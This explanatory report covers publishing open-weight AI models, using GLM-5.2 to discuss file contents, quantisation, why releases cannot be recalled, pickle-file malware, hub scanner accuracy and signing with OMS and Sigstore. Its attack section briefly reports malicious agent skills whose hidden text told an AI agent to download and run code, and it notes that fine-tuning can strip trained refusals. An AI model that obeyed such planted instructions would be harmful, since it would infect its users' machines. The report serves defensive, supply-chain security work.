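# Publishing AI model weights: checking that copies are authentic, and the risks of wide availability

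## What is released when a model's weights are published?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists mainly of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples and goals the developer has chosen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Some developers keep their models closed, which means that the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers can use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Other developers release open-weight models by posting the weights where anyone can download them. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without asking the developer, change it and pass it on.

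Open weights let companies keep their data in-house and let researchers look inside a model. But a file of numbers from an impostor looks much like one from the developer, so recipients need a way to check that their copy is authentic. Criminals can also get a capable model as easily as hospitals can. By the summer of 2026, Chinese open-weight models had come close to the best American closed ones, and the US government was weighing closer scrutiny of them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" in an open letter, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

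GLM-5.2 is a convenient example because much of its distribution is visible. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the model on Hugging Face on 16 June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026). Hugging Face is a model hub, a website that stores and distributes model files. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3, a successor of the same size and architecture.

### What the files contain

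A language model's weights are stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers with one or more dimensions. The model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by several tensors. A configuration file gives the dimensions. The upload log *Add files using upload-large-folder tool* reproduces this file for GLM-5.1, the predecessor on which Z.ai built GLM-5.2. GLM-5.1 turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and has 78 layers. Each layer after the first three has 256 "experts" (blocks of weights), of which only eight process any given token, and one additional shared expert that processes every token.

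Those dimensions show that most of the weights are in the experts. Each expert has three tensors of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or about 37.7 million weights. The 256 experts in a layer have 9.66 billion weights, and the experts in 75 such layers have about 725 billion. That is about 97% of the 744 billion total given on the developer's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

On Hugging Face, the official file listing of *GLM-5.2* starts with a few small text files and goes on to weight files of about 5.36 GB each. There are 282 of these, and at two bytes per weight a typical one holds some 2.7 billion weights. An index file records which tensor is in which weight file. The other files are tiny by comparison, but the model does not work properly without them:

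- The configuration (3.7 kB) tells the software how to assemble the tensors into layers.
- The tokenizer (20 MB) splits text into tokens and gives each one a number.
- The chat template (5 kB) adds markers to a conversation, so that the model can tell the user's words from its own earlier replies.
- The generation settings (194 bytes) hold defaults, such as how much randomness to use when picking the next token.

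Editing the chat template can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, so checking only the weight files does not verify the whole release. Some releases also include program code for designs that the common loading software does not yet support. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its makers' guide *zai-org/GLM-5.2* includes a setting for one of the third-party copies that enables "trust-remote-code", an option that lets the loading software run code that comes with a model.

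### How large the model is, and what it takes to run

The size of a model on disk is the number of weights times the space that each one takes. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 in a 16-bit version (two bytes per weight) and an 8-bit version (one byte). Other people have made 4-bit versions. The arithmetic is:

- 744 billion × 2 bytes = 1,488 GB
- 744 billion × 1 byte = 744 GB
- 744 billion × ½ byte = 372 GB

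The actual files are somewhat larger than the developer's weight count implies. Hugging Face's collection page for *GLM-5.2* lists 753 billion weights, while the developer, Z.ai, gives 744 billion. Z.ai probably leaves out an extra layer that speeds up writing by predicting several tokens ahead, since the difference is about the size of one layer of experts. The gap is wider for NVIDIA's four-bit copy, which takes up about 465 GB because NVIDIA reduced only the experts to four bits and kept the rest at eight or sixteen.

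Shrinking a model in this way is called quantisation. A 16-bit weight can take tens of thousands of different values and a 4-bit weight only sixteen, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value, which loses some accuracy, and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, a set of quantised copies from Unsloth, a company that specialises in them, includes versions as small as about one bit per weight. Unsloth compared the copies with the original and found the 4-bit one nearly lossless. The 2-bit copy was 84% smaller than the original and scored around 82% on "top-1" accuracy, which in tests of this kind normally means how often the copy and the original rank the same next token as most likely. The 1-bit copy was 86% smaller and scored about 76%.

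To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Only about 40 billion weights are active for any one token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. The standard setup in vLLM's guide is a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs of 141 GB each, for a total of 1,128 GB. The 8-bit version fits and leaves room for the working memory that long conversations need. The 16-bit version is too large for one such server, and vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5* gives a two-server setup for an earlier model of the same size.

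Hobbyists can run the model on less hardware. SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* describes running a 3-bit copy on one consumer graphics card, with most of the model in ordinary memory, at four tokens a second. That is slow for conversation and impractical for long programming tasks. Unsloth got about 21.6 tokens a second from the 1-bit copy on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, though with the loss of accuracy just described.

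Downloading the model is much easier than running it. The 16-bit files fit on a two-terabyte disk and take about three hours and twenty minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Hugging Face's collection page lists 2.73 million downloads of the 16-bit version and 1.69 million of the 8-bit one. Those figures surely include many repeated and automated requests, so they are a poor measure of how many people are running the model. The difference between downloading and running is greater for larger models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, so it would take up 1,400 GB even at four bits.

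### From one upload to many copies

Z.ai posted GLM-5.2 in two places, Hugging Face and a second hub called ModelScope. Other people took it from there.

Some people simply copied the model. *GLM-5.2*, by The-JDdev, is a re-upload to Hugging Face under an unrelated account. Its weight files match the official ones in listed size, and its description file is about twice as long. Equal sizes do not show equal contents, since anyone can change a weight without changing the length of the file. Recipients can check the contents with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. The GLM-5.1 upload log gives a 64-character hash for each weight file, which a recipient can recompute after downloading. That helps only if the recipient got the right hash from someone trustworthy. A developer can therefore add a digital signature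 by signing the hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved them.

Others have altered the model to make derivative models. The Hugging Face page for harmya-modal's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* gives a count of 141 quantised versions. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* alone was downloaded 480,497 times in a month. Every weight in a quantised copy may differ from the original, so its hashes cannot match the developer's even if the copy was made in good faith.

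Fine-tuning goes further than rounding by continuing the training on new examples, which changes the weights and the model's behaviour. jelegend's *GLM-5.2-FP8-Finetuned*, for example, is a version adapted to software engineering. LoRA, a method that needs less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a tensor of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, a typical add-on consists of two thin tensors, 6,144 by 16 and 16 by 2,048, which together have 131,072 numbers, about 1% of the original's 12.6 million. ordlibrary's *Clawd-GLM-5.2 (LoRA)* (2026) is one such add-on. Popular model families have many derivatives. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 on Hugging Face for Qwen, the family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

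Copying also introduces accidental errors. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* (2026), a 4-bit version, at first had an index that omitted one weight file. The publisher corrected this on 19 June, three days after the original release. Anyone who had already downloaded the faulty version kept it until they noticed the error and downloaded the files again.

Most people who use a model this large will never have the files, because they rent access from a hosting company. NVIDIA offered GLM-5.2 on its own service from 2 July. The cloud company Lambda publishes instructions for running it on rented machines. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Its page *GLM 5.2* shows the hosts competing on price and speed, and one charges $0.45 per million input tokens. A customer there doesn't need a GPU but has to trust the host about which version is running.

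### Why nobody can recall a release

A closed model stays under its developer's control. When the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order in 2026, Anthropic took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline, as Stanford HAI recounts. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2, because publishing weights has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Z.ai could make the model harder to find by deleting its own pages and asking hubs and hosts to remove theirs. But a copy on a private disk would still run without Z.ai's permission or a connection to its servers, and any surviving copy can be duplicated.

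The law does not restore control either. Zhipu AI's *MIT License* (2026) for GLM-5.2 lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, with no end date. A stricter licence would give the developer grounds to sue, but no way to get the files back. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a prohibition in Meta's licence. The legal basis for such licences is also uncertain. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

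Whoever runs a copy of the model also controls its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. A developer can train some safeguards into the weights, such as a habit of refusing to help with an attack, and run others around the model, such as input and output filters, logs, and bans for abusive accounts. Trained refusals come with the published weights, but fine-tuning can weaken or remove them. Anyone running a copy who wants the other safeguards has to add them.

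### Degrees of openness

Z.ai calls GLM-5.2 "open-source", and much of the press uses the word for any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, is stricter. Its *Open Source AI Definition* requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The Initiative argues that people can exercise these freedoms only if they have what a skilled person would need to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and detailed information about the training data. A developer that cannot share the data itself must provide a full description of it instead.

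GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence but does not meet this standard for data. Z.ai has published the software it uses for one stage of training and a technical report on the GLM-5 series. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* nevertheless lists GLM-5 among models that come as "parameters without the process", and names OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as a project that releases everything.

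| | Closed | Open-weight | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's servers | Free to download | Free to download |
| Code | Withheld | Enough to run the model; training code usually withheld | All of it, including training code |
| Training data | Withheld | Usually withheld | Released, or described in full |
| Licence | Terms of service | Varies, from MIT to commercial limits | Any use, change or sharing |
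| Example | GPT-5, Claude | GLM-5.2 | OLMo |

Licences in the middle column differ a good deal. RedMonk notes that Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model have more restrictive terms than a standard open-source licence.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute, argued in August 2026 that downloadable weights are not enough for science. "That's not an open model. That's open distribution," he said. Without the training data, outsiders cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups. The institute's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which calls for the code, the tooling and either the training data or an auditable account of it.

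Landay is right about reproducing and explaining a model, since weights record the result of training and not the steps that led to it. But the article goes too far in claiming that researchers without the training data can only observe a finished system "from the outside". With the weights, they can read the model's internal calculations, switch off parts of it and retrain it, none of which a closed model's customers can ordinarily do. The dangers of release also don't depend on whether a model meets the definition, because a person who wants to misuse it needs the weights and hardware but has little use for a description of the training data.

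### Authentic, safe to use, fit to publish

People who ask whether an open-weight model can be trusted often treat three questions as one. One is whether the files are authentic, meaning that the developer published them. Hashes, signatures and keys can give a definite answer to this question.

A developer can sign a model that contains a flaw or hidden behaviour, so a valid signature does not guarantee that the model is safe to use. A fine-tuned copy that fails every comparison with the original may still suit a particular hospital or bank better than the original. Judging whether a model is safe and suitable requires testing it and knowing what the user wants it for.

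Whether a model should be public depends on what anyone who obtains it could do with it. A company may verify that its copy is authentic, test it thoroughly and use it for years without trouble, while a criminal group uses an identical copy to break into other people's computers. The company's checks would not have revealed that risk, which falls largely on people who never downloaded the model.

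## Can a downloaded model harm the computer that loads it?

A downloaded model can harm the computer that loads it. Its weights are only numbers, but some file formats for storing them can also hold instructions, which software runs when it opens the file. A malicious file can do whatever the person who opened it could do on that computer, such as read saved passwords or send documents to a stranger. Newer formats prevent this by storing only data, but they don't protect against harmful code in the scripts that often come with a model. A fake OpenAI release that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 did its harm through such a script.

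### Why opening a file can run code

Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, and pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. An object can be almost anything a running program holds, including a whole model with its layers and settings. Pickle saves a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python follows those instructions when somebody loads the file.

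Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the instructions that matter for security into three kinds:

- Import instructions fetch a function or other object by name from the Python libraries on the computer.
- Invocation instructions call a function with arguments that the file supplies.
- Alteration instructions change an object that already exists.

Legitimate model files in Python's pickle format need to fetch and call functions when they load, typically one that turns stored bytes into a tensor. An attacker's file can instead fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with any command the attacker chooses. Python treats the two alike because both are ordinary function calls. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this back to 2011.

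Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file begins with a short header that lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading software can only copy numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format. GGUF, which Unsloth uses for its copies of GLM-5.2, is also a data format, although it can also hold settings and a chat template alongside the weights.

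Pickle files are still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The later study left out older repositories, so the lower figure does not show that pickle use has declined. Large language models now mostly come in the safer formats, but people who adapt them can reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings.

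### What data-only formats leave exposed

A safetensors file does not describe how to assemble its tensors into a working model, so a model with a new design may still need the Python files that "trust-remote-code" allows to run. These files are ordinary programs, so a malicious one is as dangerous as a malicious pickle file.

The chat template is a less obvious route. Developers usually write it in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, and the loading software runs it each time it prepares a conversation for the model. Well-designed software restricts the template to handling text. Without that restriction, a malicious template could access the rest of the computer.

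The software that loads a model can also have bugs. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, looked for flaws in tools that their makers promote as secure. These included Keras, a toolkit that describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a "safe mode" for loading. They found six previously unknown flaws, some of them in the safe mode, and each let a crafted model run any code the attacker chose. In a survey, they also found that practitioners put too much trust in settings with reassuring names.

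These results are limited evidence against safetensors, because the flaws were in tools that rebuild a complete model from the file, which takes far more complicated software than copying numbers into memory. But any program that reads files can have a bug that a malicious file could exploit, even if the format is safe.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An impostor then created a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the description differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The function that fetched the attackers'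 commands was called "verify checksum integrity", which made it look like a check for tampering. On Windows, the script fetched a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, it failed silently.

The repository topped the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two auto-generated patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were. Some of the same accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. The repositories' names imitated versions of popular models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer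 advised anyone who had run its script on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it.

At about the same time, the security company Acronis reported a wider campaign on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons ("skills") for the AI agent OpenClaw. Acronis found nearly 600 malicious skills from 13 developer accounts, two of which were responsible for 533, according to SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution*. The skills spread password stealers, cryptocurrency miners and other malware to Windows and Mac computers. Some used hidden text that instructed the agent to download and run code. On Hugging Face, the attackers used repositories to store malware that other programs then fetched, so a victim did not have to load a model.

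Some press coverage makes the problem with models themselves look larger and more sudden than it is. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes hundreds of malicious models on Hugging Face, but it combines findings from several companies that go back to 2024. In the article's largest figure, the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700. That figure is based on scanner warnings, most of which are false in general.

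The documented attacks through pickle files are smaller. ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 and named the technique "nullifAI". Both models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack on particular people.

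The best estimate of how common such files are comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, along with 40,000 from the hubs ModelScope and Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Many of the others are probably demonstrations by researchers, since 16 of the 84 "malicious" files in an older test collection did nothing worse than print a message.

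One of the two real attacks was a 10 kB file presented as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights. It stayed online for three days without any of the platform's scanners flagging it, and had been downloaded 108 times by the time Ali and Case detected it.

### How hub scanners work and how often they fail

Hugging Face runs a general virus scanner on every uploaded file and PickleScan on pickle files. It has also added scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of comparable scanning at Kaggle.

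PickleScan reads a file's instructions without executing them and identifies which functions the file would import. It compares their names with lists of safe and dangerous functions, and Hugging Face shows the result on the model's page. Other scanners work similarly but use different lists.

The name of a function in a model file is weak evidence of what the file will do with it. Python's "getattr", for example, looks up part of an object by name. Files for YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, use it to rebuild the model, but attackers can use it too. A scanner will therefore flag harmless YOLO models if it treats "getattr" as dangerous, and may miss an attack if it ignores the function.

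Researchers have measured both kinds of error. The first test in the table used the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues collected. The second used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, including nearly all the files from the first. The last column covers the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

| Scanner | First test, run by Ali and Case | Second test, run by Qin and colleagues | Found on Hugging Face |
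|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (Protect AI) | Missed 11%, falsely flagged 6% | Missed 8%, falsely flagged 5% | Missed 71% |
| PickleScan | Missed 6%, falsely flagged 6% | Missed 0%, falsely flagged 29% | Missed 44% |
| Fickling | Missed 98%, falsely flagged 100% | Missed 1%, falsely flagged 99.5% | Missed 20% |
| ModelAudit | Missed 2%, falsely flagged 36% | Not tested | Missed 7% |

PickleScan's 0% makes it look more accurate than it is, because Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only for files that a scanner managed to read, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to read seven of the malicious ones. The two studies also report very different miss rates for Fickling even though their test files overlap, so the researchers must have set it up or interpreted its output differently. The last column is probably the best guide to how scanners perform on new uploads, but 41 files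 is a small sample, and it contains only attacks that Ali and Case's own tool could detect.

False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are so rare. When Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, the scanners flagged a total of 565, of which only eight were malicious. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 recent files with a Hugging Face scan result and found that about a third were labelled "caution" and 21 were labelled "unsafe". They inspected those 21 by hand and found that all were harmless. People who see that many warnings will reasonably start to ignore them.

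Newer tools try to detect what a file does instead of which names it contains. DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, traces the file's instructions without running the risky ones, then uses a language model to check whether the result looks like normal loading. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious files and falsely flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model, though. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files, and most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack.

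Ali and Case's ModelShield runs the model and monitors its requests to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the missed files, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and it is arguably correct to pass a file that only prints a message. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. ModelShield would also miss an attack that waits for a date or input that doesn't occur during the test.

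### Defences, from strongest to weakest

The best protection is to accept weights only in a data-only format such as safetensors. This completely prevents pickle attacks, including new ones. It does not protect against malicious code or templates in the repository, bugs in the loading software, or weights deliberately trained to misbehave.

For models that exist only as pickle files, the widely used toolkit PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since late 2024, that permits only a short list of functions. In Kellas and colleagues' tests, the loader stopped all 84 malicious files, a better record than any of the existing scanners in the table, but it also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader could not load. The makers of some libraries have responded by turning off the restriction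 in their own code, so a user may lose the protection without knowing. PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' own tool, uses a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It stopped the same 84 files and refused 51 harmless ones.

The next defence is to refuse code from the repository, by leaving "trust-remote-code" off and not running any scripts that come with the model. Anyone who did this was safe from the fake Privacy Filter. However, some new models will not run without their own code. A user can wait until the standard software supports the design, or read the code and keep to that exact version, since the repository's owner can change the code at any time. Templates and loader bugs remain a risk.

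Users can limit the damage from a malicious model by opening it in a virtual machine or container that has no passwords, private files or internet connection. The model has to stay there while in use, because in 19 of Ali and Case's 41 cases the malicious code ran only when someone used the model. Normal behaviour in isolation is weak evidence that a model is safe to move elsewhere, because malicious code can check for signs of a virtual machine, as the program behind the fake Privacy Filter did. A model that does useful work also usually needs some real data, which malicious code in the same environment could read or corrupt.

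Scanning comes last because attackers have repeatedly got past scanners and most warnings are false. It is still worth doing because it is free and catches many known attacks. Ali and Case recommend combining scanners that read files with tools that run them, because each kind catches attacks that the other misses. Even a good scanner takes time. In a later round of scans, which ran until August 2026, ModelShield detected one malicious model within an hour of its upload, but the model's download counter already showed 126.

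## How can a recipient check that the files are the ones the developer published?

The recipient can compare the files with a list of hashes that the developer has digitally signed, but must already know which key or identity the developer signs with. Free software does the comparison with one command, and the mathematics behind it is reliable. In practice, though, only a few developers are known to sign their models, and the software that runs models rarely checks signatures automatically.

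### What a hash can show

SHA-256, the most common hash function for model files, produces a 256-bit number. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, and a random file has only a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of matching, or about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash can therefore be treated as identical.

An attacker who breaks into a hub and replaces a weight file can also replace the hash on the same page with the new file's, so a recipient who takes both from that page will find that they match. The hash check still catches a damaged download, and NVIDIA's model-serving software runs this check automatically. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* presents the signature check as a separate step that complements the hash check.

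A hash is better evidence when it comes from a source independent of the download, such as the developer's own website, a second hub or a colleague who downloaded the model earlier. Many software teams also save ("pin") the hash of the version they first installed and reject anything else. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a saved hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone saved it, not that they were ever the right bytes. A signature can fill that gap because it connects the bytes to the developer.

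### One signature for many files

Nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature without the signer's secret key. But a large model has hundreds of files, and if each were signed separately, an attacker could combine signed weights with a signed tokenizer from another release, and every signature would pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) also explains why signing the whole model as one block works badly. A small edit to a settings file would mean reprocessing the entire block, and a recipient who needed one file would have to download everything to check it.

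OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) solves both problems by signing a list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format two months later. It works with any type of model file and has four layers, from the inside out:

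- The manifest lists every file in the release with its hash.
- The in-toto statement puts that list into a standard form for claims about software. It pairs each file path with a hash and has a field for the type of claim, so other tools can read it.
- The signing envelope, in a format called DSSE, holds the statement and the signature over it.
- The Sigstore bundle adds what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

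The result is one small file, often called model.sig, that sits beside the model. Because it is separate, nobody has to change the model files or their formats. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes two further advantages of a list of hashes. Computers can hash many files, or portions of one very large file, in parallel. And when a hub offers the same model in several formats, recipients can check only the files they will use.

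The signature protects only the files on the list. A developer who signed the weights alone would leave the chat template unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that signers often leave out. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use would block the attack.

### From a key to an identity

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved the files. The recipient still has to know whose key it is. OMS lets a developer use a plain key pair, a certificate from a company or public authority, or Sigstore, a free service that replaces long-lived keys with ordinary logins.

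Long-lived keys are a burden because the developer must keep them secret for years, and a thief who copies one can sign anything in the developer's name. With Sigstore, the signing software needs a key for only a few minutes:

1. The software creates a new key pair on the developer's computer.
2. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub, Microsoft or a company's own login service, which issues a token confirming the account.
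3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The software signs the statement and no longer needs the secret key.
5. Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody is supposed to be able to delete.

An automated training system can do the same under its own identity, without a person logging in. Recipients can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

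The log organises its entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash depends on the ones below it. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, and the bundle includes this proof. The log also helps developers detect misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had approved it. The signature would be valid, but the company could find the unexpected entry. This works only if someone monitors the log, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) asks signers to do.

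To verify a model, the recipient gives the software the model's folder, the signature file, the signer's expected identity and the login service that should have confirmed that identity. The software checks the signature and the identity, hashes the files on disk, and compares the results with the signed list of hashes. Red Hat demonstrated this on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2. The check succeeded on the complete model and failed with the error "Signature mismatch" after Red Hat deleted one configuration file.

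### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory publishes version 1.1 of a model in 100 files: 95 weight files of 5 GB each and five small text files. The manifest has 100 lines and is about 10 kB. The laboratory protects all 475 GB by signing those 10 kB as release@lab.example. The table shows the results of several attacks by someone who controls the download site, and of one attack on the laboratory itself.

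| Attack | Signature | Hashes | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one byte in file 37 | Valid | 99 of 100 match | The hash comparison |
| Change the byte and edit the manifest to match | Invalid | All match | The signature check |
| Change the byte and sign a new manifest | Valid, from another identity | All match | The identity check |
| Put back version 1.0 with its original signature | Valid | All match | A check of the version or a saved hash |
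| Alter the model before the laboratory signs it | Valid | All match | None of these checks |

Re-signing works against careless recipients because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate. If an attacker signs as someone@mail.example, the signature, hashes and log entry are all valid, and only the signer's identity is wrong. Sigstore's software therefore requires the recipient to supply the expected identity. This check helps only if the recipient gets that identity from somewhere other than the attacker's download page, such as the laboratory's own website or an earlier release.

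Restoring an old version is harder to detect because the laboratory did make and sign version 1.0. An attacker might want people to use it because it has a flaw that version 1.1 fixed. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this a rollback attack and notes that a different model signed by the same developer would also pass a signature check. For KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, he proposes checking the model's name and, where available, its version as well as the signer. However, OMS does not require developers to include a version number in the signed statement. It is more dependable to save the hash of version 1.1's manifest and accept nothing else. The recipient still would not learn from this check that version 1.2 has come out, which Kliukovkin lists as an open question.

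The recipient has to treat a missing signature as a failure, because an attacker who controls the site can change the model and delete the signature next to it. The recipient should also check the files as close as possible to when they are used, because someone with access to the recipient's own disk could alter them after the check.

Checking can be quick if the files are hashed while they download. In Kliukovkin's tests on files of up to 140 GB, this added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing afterwards added 53% for the largest model, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again. On the fairly slow cloud disk used in the tests, rereading the 16-bit version of GLM-5.2 would take about three and a half hours. These figures don't include checking the signature, which Kliukovkin did not time, but that time does not grow with the size of the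 model.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest known adopter. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's security guide instead describes signing every model as an eventual goal, but that wording may be older.

NVIDIA's instructions tell customers to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled the whole service could replace all three. Taking a hash from a compromised page has the same problem. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the certificate from an earlier download and investigating any unexpected change.

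IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. This works better for models on someone else's hub, because breaking into the hub would not let an attacker sign as IBM. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach, which Google prototyped with Kaggle, the model hub it owns. The hub signs each model automatically during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity, then verifies the signature and shows the result on the model's page. Because authors have nothing new to learn, far more of them might end up with signed models. The case study describes OMS as "integrated" into Kaggle, but the details it gives are of an experiment.

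Automatic signing by a hub gives weaker protection than signing by the developer. A thief with an author's password could upload an altered model, and the hub would sign it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the same problem in software registries that sign uploads, where a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a real one. The hub also decides who counts as the owner of an account, so an attacker who took over its login system could sign as anyone. CoSAI's claim that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor is true only if the distributor does not control the signing identity and the recipient checks the signature.

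There is little evidence on overall adoption. Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), but nobody appears to have published a count of how many have OMS signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which predates OMS, compared Hugging Face with three software registries and found that requiring signatures increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality. It also found that authors who began signing tended to continue.

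Experience with ordinary software suggests that voluntary signing spreads slowly. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, which are recorded changes to program code, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. A commit is a much smaller event than a model release, so the comparison is loose. Kliukovkin found that recipients still have to check models manually as they arrive on a server. The KServe proposal would automate this check but was still under review in July 2026.

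### Account names that change hands

Without signatures, people mostly identify a model by its account and title on a hub, as in zai-org/GLM-5.2. Programs use the same name to download the model automatically. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that such a name can later refer to a stranger's files.

When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, the account name became available again. Anyone could then register the name and create a model with the old title, and programs that still referred to the old model would download the new one. Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. When DentalAI deletes its account, its model disappears and the programs that use it stop working, which alerts their owners. An attacker then registers the name and uploads an altered model,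 and the programs load it and start working again.

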